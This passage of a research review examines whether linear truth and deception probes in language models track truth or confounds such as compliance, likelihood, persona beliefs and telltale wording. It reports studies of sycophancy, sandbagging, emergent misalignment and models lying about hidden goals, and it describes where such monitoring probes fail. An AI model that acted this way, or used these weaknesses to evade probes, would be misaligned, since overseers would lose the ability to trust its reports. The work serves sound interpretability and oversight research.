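| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Cooney DYL | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
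| MacDiarmid CP | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The shared persona prompt lowered some scores sharply. Cooney DYL fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the flat-earther's answer above the true one. Inserting an answer the model would not have given in that context does not fully explain the drop, because when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, Cooney DYL scored 0.991. The average over all ten rows was 0.798 with the assistant prompt, compared with 0.676 under the persona prompts.

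Seven of the eight earlier designs, including both versions of Marks/Bürger, scored below chance on the compliance test. Goldowsky-Dill SD scored 0.956, but this is not good evidence that it tracks truth. It scored 0.000 on the persona-belief test and 0.196 on the persona data with the original prompts. Its sign was chosen by experiment and is the opposite of what the wording of its question suggests. With the sign flipped, it would score 1.000 on persona belief and 0.044 on compliance, much like several other probes.

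Likelihood was a less common problem. Only Goldowsky-Dill RepE scored below 0.5, and both versions of Marks/Bürger were nearly perfect, possibly because their fitting data included negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had found that negation often makes the false statement the more probable text, so the data contained cases where truth conflicted with likelihood, but none where truth conflicted with obedience.

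The results are less uniform in the Gemma models. Cundy DolusChat scored 0.989 on the compliance test in Gemma 3, and Cooney DYL scored 0.990 in Gemma 4. The same fitting data can therefore produce a probe that tracks compliance in one model and truth in another, at least on this test.

### A probe fitted on disobedient true answers

To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, they used the system prompt to tell the model to always answer "No", then asked as the user whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both replies and labelled "Yes" as honest because it is correct. The model assigns the obedient false reply more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability, so the true reply is also the less likely one in these examples.

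The resulting probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompts and 1.000 on all three tests. The perfect scores on compliance and likelihood were expected, since the researchers had built the fitting data to separate those properties from truth. The persona-belief score is slightly more informative because no fitting example gave a character a false belief, but three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000 on that test.

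The persona data are the harder test, and the probe did well on them even though it wasn't trained on any personas. It scored lowest on fictional characters. For a British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, it scored 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3.

Von Klinski and colleagues take these results as evidence that properties such as compliance at least partly explain why earlier probes failed on the personas. The table only partly supports this. Cundy DolusChat scored 0.032 on compliance and 0.901 under the shared persona prompts, so a probe can fail badly on the formatting rule and still rank the characters' answers well. Changes to probe design also affected the two scores by different amounts. Moving the Marks/Bürger Truth probe from the last token of the statement to the end-of-reply marker raised its shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898, but its compliance score rose only from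 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the disobedient answers to the Lie version then raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

Cooney DYL in Gemma 4 shows the opposite combination. It scored at least 0.990 on all three tests and 1.000 on the persona data with the original prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompts, where the researchers' own probe scored 0.988. None of the three rival properties explains this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. One candidate is the follow-up question, "Did you lie?" If the model answers it in character as the flat-earther, the factual answer counts as the lie. Nobody has tested this, and the persona-belief test cannot rule it out, because Nora's prompt describes a belief without asking the model to speak as someone who holds it.

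### Deception probes and the instruction they came from

A probe fitted on honest and dishonest instructions has a more basic problem than aliasing. In the Goldowsky-Dill RepE recipe, every reply is a true statement and only the instruction differs, so truth does not vary. The recipe also drops the last five tokens, so the probe is fitted on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that completes the fact.

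In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and tested them on three deception datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

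These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, two probes with the same name can differ greatly because one came from the prompt "Pretend you are a deceptive person" and the other from a prompt about concealment. The default wording gave AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. The lowest was for scenarios from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie about facts they know. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised that score to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose that wording after seeing the results.

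In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flags the truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe fitted with instructions about overt lies scores it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe would be tracking the answer the prompt prescribes.

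They conclude more generally that instruction-based probes detect an "intent" to deceive, but matching the instructions more closely to the type of deception helped somewhat. They generated test data for 16 types, such as bluffing and forgery. For 8 of these types, the probe fitted for that type ranked among the top three on its data, compared with about 3 types expected by chance.

But a probe can respond to the instruction without detecting intent. When Jayabahu fitted similar probes in the secret-bit game, the probes did not rank actual lying consistently, and they still separated the two instructions when the reply stated no value. A narrower label, such as "the prompt asked for deception", fits the evidence without assuming that the model has formed a plan.

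*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by asking them to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to the summary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the probes' outputs tracked the answer the instructions called for rather than whether the statement was true.

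### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They collected statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirically, logically, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. For each kind, they fitted a logistic regression to Llama 3.3 70B's activations, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

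A probe fitted on any one of the five kinds of statement generally worked on the others. For example, a probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. This is good evidence of convergent validity, since the statements differ in subject and in what makes them true. It is weaker evidence of discriminant validity, because in all five sets the true reply is also the one the user would expect.

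The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then added a short biography of an expert user who favours a particular option. They count it as a "lie" when the model switches to the user's option, and as "honest" when the user favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detected only agreement could not tell them apart.

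Some switches may not be lies, because a user who claims a doctorate in the subject provides some evidence, and the model may have changed its mind. The model switched less often when it had been more confident in its original answer, which fits persuasion as well as flattery. If the model was persuaded, a probe for its current belief should not flag the new answer.

The other dataset reverses what the user expects. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the reply is either a true or a false statement. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because these violate the user's expectation. A probe would therefore have an AUROC of 0 against their labels if it followed ground truth perfectly, and 1 if it followed the user's expectation perfectly. A score of 0.55 fits neither case, and is roughly what the two-coordinate toy model gives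 when truth and the prescribed answer are equally strong.

### What a jointly fitted probe has in common

Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence of a domain-general truth direction that the separate fits had missed. The result certainly shows that one direction can classify every dataset, even though the separately fitted probes transferred poorly.

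However, "truth" is a doubtful name for the joint direction, because the positive label goes to true statements in the five ordinary sets but to false ones in the expectation-inverted set. Across all the sets, the positive label is closer to "gives the answer the context calls for", which is one of the alternative interpretations a truth probe has to rule out.

Von Klinski and colleagues used the same Llama model and also included replies given under an instruction to answer falsely, but labelled those replies by factual accuracy. Their probe succeeded too. The two groups used different layers and tokens, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that truth and the prescribed answer are both linearly decodable in this model, and that the labels on cases where they conflict determine which one the probe tracks.

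A probe that works when fitted on several datasets together may also combine several narrower directions. Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared across datasets and fitted new probes on one dataset at a time. The new probes still classified their own dataset well but were close to chance on the others. When they selectively erased one kind of truth, some probes still transferred between datasets and others no longer did. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist, which they call a "truthfulness spectrum".

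They could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes, but not from the ordinary cosine similarity, which explained 56% of the variance in AUROC. Their alternative explained 98%. For two probe directions u and w, it is

cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 100 and 0.01, and two probes with directions (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. The formula gives 0.995, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. Comparisons of directions by angle alone can therefore exaggerate how differently two probes behave.

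The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The 98% is less surprising given that one of the probes is fitted on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly. Another probe whose scores correlate with it should do well too. The measure also needs labels from the test domain to fit the first probe, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

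### Sycophancy before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat models.

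This might help explain why assistant training makes models more sycophantic, as Ying and colleagues suggest, but finding a difference in geometry does not show that the difference causes the behaviour. The result also depends on how they fitted the probes, since in two pairs of Qwen models the gap appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the size of the probe's weights. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

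Other researchers have designed sycophancy data so that agreement alone does not identify a sycophantic reply. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right, so a probe that had learned only agreement would misclassify them. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, make the assistant agree in every example and label the reply by whether the user's claim is false. This removes agreement as a cue, but the label now depends only on the claim's truth value, so a probe fitted on it could be an ordinary truth probe.

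### Familiar wording

Likelihood can also affect truth probes when no prompt encourages a false answer. True statements tend to resemble a model's training text more closely than false ones do, so familiar wording could help a probe tell them apart. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well true and false statements separate as the wording becomes less familiar. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reordered words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*.

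To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over the N tokens of the statement, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a small neural-network probe and the model's own "true or false" answers all started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but all three declined as perplexity rose. The neural-network probe's performance also declined on three question-and-answer datasets, and restricting one of them to questions the model had originally answered correctly made little difference.

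Haller and colleagues fitted new probes on each altered version, so the decline means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves, not that a frozen probe had failed in a new setting. Haller and colleagues interpret this as brittle knowledge. It could equally mean that the model no longer recognises a misspelt name. Neither explanation requires the original probe to have been tracking familiarity.

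Two of the alterations do not fit a simple likelihood-based account. Translation reduced the AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Adding "not" changed neither perplexity nor the neural-network probe's AUROC. Earlier probes had failed on negated statements when researchers applied them unchanged, so those failures came from the fitted probes rather than the activations.

Wu and Wei partly control for wording by pairing truth examples that differ only in the answer, as in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by spotting particular words. With a million labels, the error of their multi-layer probe (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion parameters). But a larger model may also be better at assigning the true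 ending a higher probability, so the improvement does not show whether the probe detects truth or likelihood.

### Telltale words in the transcript

Transcripts often mention the behaviour a probe is meant to detect, and that text may be an easier cue than anything the model represents about the behaviour. Wu and Wei found that, in many publicly available safety datasets, the label can be read from the words alone. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). Removing revealing text, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

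Filtering a transcript might damage a probe for other reasons, for example by removing useful context. The researchers therefore also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes scored 0.58 on the biased models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 on the sandbagging models, compared with 0.89, which left almost no usable signal for sandbagging. These results concern behaviours rather than factual truth, but they are relevant to any deception probe fitted on prompts containing words such as "dishonest".

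*The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML study, reports an even larger fall in AUROC for probes that detect malicious requests. The score dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. Losing those cues alone would reduce AUROC to about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the remaining text pushed the probes towards the wrong answer.

Some probes can detect lying when the text gives no clue. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, though only one was lying. The paper's probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. That probe was a small transformer that combined activations from many layers and tokens, so its success does not show that a single linear direction would have been enough.

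## Role-play and the question of whose truth is represented

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that the luminiferous aether carries light waves, which a naturalist of the time could reasonably have believed. The same model would deny this as an ordinary assistant. A truth probe applied to the sentence should give a low score if it measures truth in the world or the model's default belief, and a high score if it measures the character's view. A label such as "truth direction" doesn't specify which of these the probe should measure.

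### Three standards for one sentence

Von Klinski and colleagues used the model's default belief to decide what counted as a lie. They sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and counted as a lie any later answer that contradicted the assistant's view, even one given in character. They did this for safety, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a part. But people usually call a statement a lie when the speaker believes it is false, and a model in character may not have a belief of its own separate from the character's.

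The right standard is different for other purposes. Someone checking a model's output for errors needs to know what is true in the world, including where the model is wrong. Studying how a model imitates Darwin requires Darwin's own views. Reversing some of the factual labels wouldn't capture those views, because Darwin had no opinion about DNA and a probe with only two labels can't represent having no opinion.

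A model could also represent several of these at once. Zhu and colleagues gave models short stories in which the main character's belief may be mistaken. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), linear probes could accurately read both what the character believed and what was actually true. Finding one in the activations is therefore no evidence that the other is missing.

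### Probe scores under historical personas

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether truth-probe scores move towards a character's beliefs. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the character would probably have believed, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The probe should score both sets alike if it follows the facts, and the believed statements higher if it follows the character.

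The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these characters in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, in which the model learns to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's worldview, and then trains on the character's descriptions of itself

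For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misaligned much more broadly. After they fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine.

They fitted their probes on plain true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. To compare models, they rescaled each score s using the average scores of true and false statements, m_T and m_F:

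z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

A typical false statement therefore gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. The "lift" is the change in z. In an invented example, the false and true averages are −4 and 4 before training and a statement scores −1, so z = 3/8 = 0.375. After training, the averages are −5 and 3 and the statement scores −1.6, so z = 3.4/8 = 0.425. The lift is +0.05 even though the raw score fell.

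In Llama, persona fine-tuning also raised scores by about 0.05 for statements the character would have believed. These ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, already well above a typical falsehood. Statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86. Emergent misalignment raised scores by 0.28, but on different statements, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. Simple factual falsehoods hardly moved (+0.01). Some of the statements that moved are value judgements, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, so a probe that responded partly to approval might also score them higher. Approval cannot be the whole explanation, because scores rose at least as much for denials that an atrocity took place.

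The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play is "shallow". This holds up well for the contrast between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment, because the lift from emergent misalignment was even larger with the original model's probe than with a refitted one. With equal numbers of training examples, emergent misalignment also moved Llama's scores further than character training did (+0.44 against +0.17 at about 7,000 examples).

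Open Character Training is harder to place. The researchers put it between the other two, but in Qwen its position depends on the probe. With probes refitted on each trained model, Open Character Training raised statements the character would have believed by 0.089 relative to those the character would have rejected, while persona fine-tuning raised them by 0.047. With the original probe, the figures were 0.050 and 0.089, so the order reversed.

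Role-play did affect the raw scores, which under every method fell less for statements the character would have believed than for the matched falsehoods. In one set of tests on Llama, however, 32 biographical facts about other characters produced about three-quarters of this gap, and unrelated encyclopaedia facts produced more than a third. Much of the effect in Llama therefore does not depend on the particular character, although in Qwen the effect required facts about the right one.

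A separate probe distinguished the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that "what Darwin would have accepted" and "what is true" can both be read from the activations. But this probe may have learned a simpler distinction unrelated to Darwin, because one set consists of well-known superseded theories and the other partly of invented claims.

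### Standing by a false claim

The researchers also checked whether the models acted as if they believed the false claims. In one test, they inserted a claim as the model's own reply, then had the user object, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Lift | Claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
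|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models with persona fine-tuning usually gave way to objections, often while staying in character. They still defended 65% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted, so they were not agreeing with every objection.

The lifts in the table are not fully comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is how much believed falsehoods gained relative to rejected ones, while the other two are lifts without that comparison. The lift for emergent misalignment comes from the two categories about atrocities, but its 56% defence rate covers all 13 categories of claim, including ordinary facts whose probe scores barely moved. Those models also defended ordinary falsehoods, so part of the 56% may be a general tendency to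 defend claims. Open Character Training produced slightly more defence than emergent misalignment with a smaller shift in the probe, which is a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

The two measures were weakly linked for individual statements. After persona fine-tuning, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to about 27% for those one standard deviation above it. But the researchers took these scores at layer 30 of Llama, and they report that their probe, fitted on raw text, performs at chance inside a chat template at layers 24 to 30, which is why they chose layer 56 for their main results. The Llama figure for Open Character Training and the tests with other characters' biographies also come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight.

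The researchers acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, especially on superseded theories, which sound more plausible than the false statements in the data used to fit the probe. They use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and the behavioural tests together, and do not claim that the model literally holds beliefs.

### Why the conversation results differ

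Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality scores reversed each time a model changed roles during a conversation, while the persona researchers found that historical personas barely moved the scores. Both groups infer from their results that role-play does not change what a model believes, but they disagree about whether the truth direction follows the role.

Their experiments differ in almost every respect. The third column below describes the test by von Klinski and colleagues, in which the probe fitted on disobedient true answers still followed the default belief.

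| | Historical personas | Conversations | Characters who deny facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Prompt, examples or fine-tuning | Many messages of dialogue | Short system prompt |
| Speaker of the scored text | User | Assistant | Assistant |
| Token | Last token of the statement | "Yes" or "No" | Marker that ends the reply |
| Fitting data | Statements as raw text | Yes/no questions in chat format | Statements and questions in chat format |
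| Measure | Average score of false statements | True answer's score minus false answer's | AUROC for true against false answers |

Who makes the claim may matter most. When a claim about the aether appears in the user's message, the model is reading someone else's words and need not represent the claim as Darwin's own. If a role affects only how the model represents its own assertions, scores in the user's turn would miss the effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that moving the statements to the assistant's turn does not significantly change the results, but the appendix it cites compares probes before and after fine-tuning and gives no scores for the assistant's turn.

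The measures could also disagree even if the models do not differ. A false answer can end up scoring higher than a true one if the true answer's score falls far enough, even when the false answer's score hardly rises. The persona researchers tested statements that are true today but that the character would have rejected. Under prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, the scores of these statements fell no further than those of other true statements. However, the researchers did not compare two opposite answers to the same question, and this check also used layer 30.

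By the end of the chakras conversation, the assistant has also repeatedly made claims of the kind the questions ask about, whereas the persona prompts describe who is speaking. Von Klinski and colleagues did not allow theirs to state the character's beliefs about the facts being tested. A probe that responds to agreement with earlier text would therefore reverse in the conversation and stay stable under the prompts.

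The type of question is a weaker explanation. Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals only for questions about the conversation's topic, but the historical statements are also relevant to the characters, and half concern the character's own field.

Von Klinski and colleagues varied only the token and found that a simple truth probe was much more robust to persona prompts with the end-of-reply marker. This comparison used short prompts, so it does not show whether the token also explains the reversals in long conversations. A researcher could test the effect of the speaker by using the same probe to score one claim from the chakras conversation in both the user's turn and the assistant's.

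### Context that should change the answer

A truth score should sometimes change with the context. For example, "The children are wet" has no truth value until a reader knows which children it is about. If the text has just described a picture of four children playing in water, the sentence is probably true, and a good probe should give it a higher score.

Schouten and colleagues measured such changes with picture descriptions like this one and with school science questions. They recorded a probe's probability for a conclusion on its own, p(h), and again after a premise that supports or contradicts it. One logistic-regression probe on Llama 2 7B was fitted without any premises, yet its average probability for the science answers moved in the right direction, from 0.50 with no premise to 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

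But premises that should have had no effect also moved the scores. The researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated one, q′, or with random characters, and divided the resulting change by the change from the real premise, q:

error = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |p(h; q) − p(h)|

If the real premise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.75 and an unrelated one lowers it to 0.40, the error is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. For the same probe, the average error was 0.90 with unrelated premises and 1.04 with random characters, so random characters moved the score about as much as the real premise did. The researchers trimmed extreme values, but conclusions that the real premise barely affects can still inflate this average because their denominator is small. Fitting the probe on examples with premises reduced both errors to between 0.5 and 0.6.

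They also tested what happens when the text says that a true premise, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere", is incorrect. If the score depended on the model's own knowledge, the remark would have no effect and the conclusion would keep its score of 0.78. If it depended on what the text says, the premise would no longer count as support and the score should fall to 0.50 or below. The average was 0.59, which is closer to the second prediction. In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, the scores followed the text more closely in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version.

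This adds a fourth standard, truth given what the text has said. It is the right standard for claims about a picture the model cannot see, but the wrong one for claims about chakras, because what is said in a conversation doesn't change whether chakras exist. The same mechanism could produce both results. Schouten and colleagues found some evidence for such a mechanism. When they shifted the activations of the premises along a probe's direction towards "false", the probabilities of conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points.

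Adarsh and colleagues similarly compared relevant and irrelevant passages, measuring the angle between their "truth vectors" with and without a passage. Their irrelevant text ranged from random characters to passages written for other statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. When passages agreed with the model's knowledge, irrelevant text often turned the vector further than they did, and a random Wikipedia extract turned it 7 degrees further. These vectors do not isolate truth, but the results suggest that a change in a direction's geometry after text is added may have little to do with what the text says.

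### What unreliable text predicts

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests why a truth direction might respond to the surrounding text at all. If falsehoods cluster in ordinary writing, spotting one helps a model predict the next words. Their toy data make the benefit exact. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as two countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as their capitals. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether y was correct has to hedge its prediction of y′. When there are many possible attributes, working out which kind of example it is reading saves the model

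H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average when it predicts y′. The saving is one bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.72 at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.08 at ρ = 0.99. This was still enough. At ρ = 0.99, a small model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear truth direction appeared much later, after about 7,500.

The model computes the direction by comparing the attribute it has stored for x with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which makes true and false examples linearly separable. Rescaling a short vector also magnifies everything else in it, so the model predicts y′ more confidently after a true statement. "True" here means matching what was frequent in training, so an error that most of the training text repeated would count as true.

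The theory predicts that false text makes a model less confident of correct answers, and Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 3 8B. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that did not happen, so an article that accurately reports cancelled meetings would add to the count.

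However, the theory does not predict a reversal during role-play. The errors in the toy data are random, so after a false statement the model stops favouring the correct answer but doesn't favour any particular wrong one. A flat-earther's errors are systematic, and a model that has learned to predict them would tend to favour one specific false answer. In the conversations studied by Lampinen and colleagues, the scores for general science questions stayed in the right order. A general signal for unreliable text would have affected those scores too, so the reversals must depend on something more specific to the topic.

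### When a representation counts as a belief

Calling any of these directions a belief requires an account of what a belief in a language model would be. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about settled questions the model should know the answer to. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone cannot identify a belief, because a representation of another property, such as "true and easy to check online", would give the same answers on settled questions.

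**Coherence** means that the representation respects logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. Coherence does little to settle whose truth a probe has found because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, "true in some other possible world" is just as coherent as "true". The same would hold for the worldview of a consistent character.

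**Uniformity** means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. A direction whose sign changes with the subject would count as requiring two methods. The probe in the chakras conversation therefore fails this standard, because its direction needs one sign for general facts and the opposite sign for the topic under discussion.

**Use** means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to write. In their example, a model that knows umbrellas keep people dry recommends taking one in the rain. If pushing that representation towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, this is evidence of use. Use is hard to test in general, because a model needs accurate beliefs both to inform people and to deceive them, but would write very different text in each case. The challenge and follow-up questions put to the historical personas do not test use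 in this sense, because they do not intervene on the activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They suggest that new information within a conversation should not generally make some of a model's beliefs disappear. A score that swings as the model argues each side of a question would do badly by that standard. This supports Lampinen and colleagues' reluctance to call the score a belief, but it also weakens the case for calling the direction "factuality".

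A model may have no single belief for a probe to find. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth in different ways for different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense, but no one direction would represent them. They think it would probably not be helpful to speak of a model's beliefs if nothing in it came close to meeting their requirements. Their requirements do not address the possibility that a role-playing model has a reasonably coherent and accurate set of commitments for each character it can play.

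The results of von Klinski and colleagues count against the most sceptical version of this view. Their single direction still scored the ordinary assistant's answers higher than the character's when both followed the character's prompt. A linear probe can therefore read something that does not depend on the character, at least after short prompts and on questions the assistant gets right. "The assistant's default belief" is a more accurate name for this than "the model's belief", because the helpful assistant is itself a persona that the model learned in training.

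## How the reading depends on layer and token position

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the layer the activations come from. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and applies it to negated ones in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the probe ranks true negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", below false ones. At layer 25, it ranks them above false ones, even though the model, sentences and fitting method are the same.

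### Why "not" reverses a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA 30B, using three of the last nine of the model's 60 layers. The classifiers judged 81% to 83% of the science statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding the affirmative science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

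They listed properties that could have coincided with truth in the fitting data, including "true and contains no negation". That property cannot explain accuracy well below 50%, because a classifier that followed it would call every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. The low scores require a property that tends to accompany falsehood in sentences containing "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed such a property. They model the activation of a statement as

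x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P separates them too, but in opposite orders.

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative statements has a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. After subtracting the topic average, its score on a negated statement is

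τ (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

This is the two-coordinate toy model again, with τp in place of the prescribed answer. The table uses invented lengths and assumes the two directions are at right angles.

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Score if ‖t_G‖ = 1, ‖t_P‖ = 2 | Score if ‖t_G‖ = 2, ‖t_P‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
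| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | −3 |

The second direction, t_P, may represent something simpler, that Paris and France belong together, because τp is +1 whenever the sentence mentions the country Paris is in, with or without "not". *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives "close association" as an example of a concept that could be mistaken for truth on a single dataset. t_P could also represent text probability, which also tends to correlate negatively with truth in negated statements. We cannot tell association from probability using only these four kinds of sentence.

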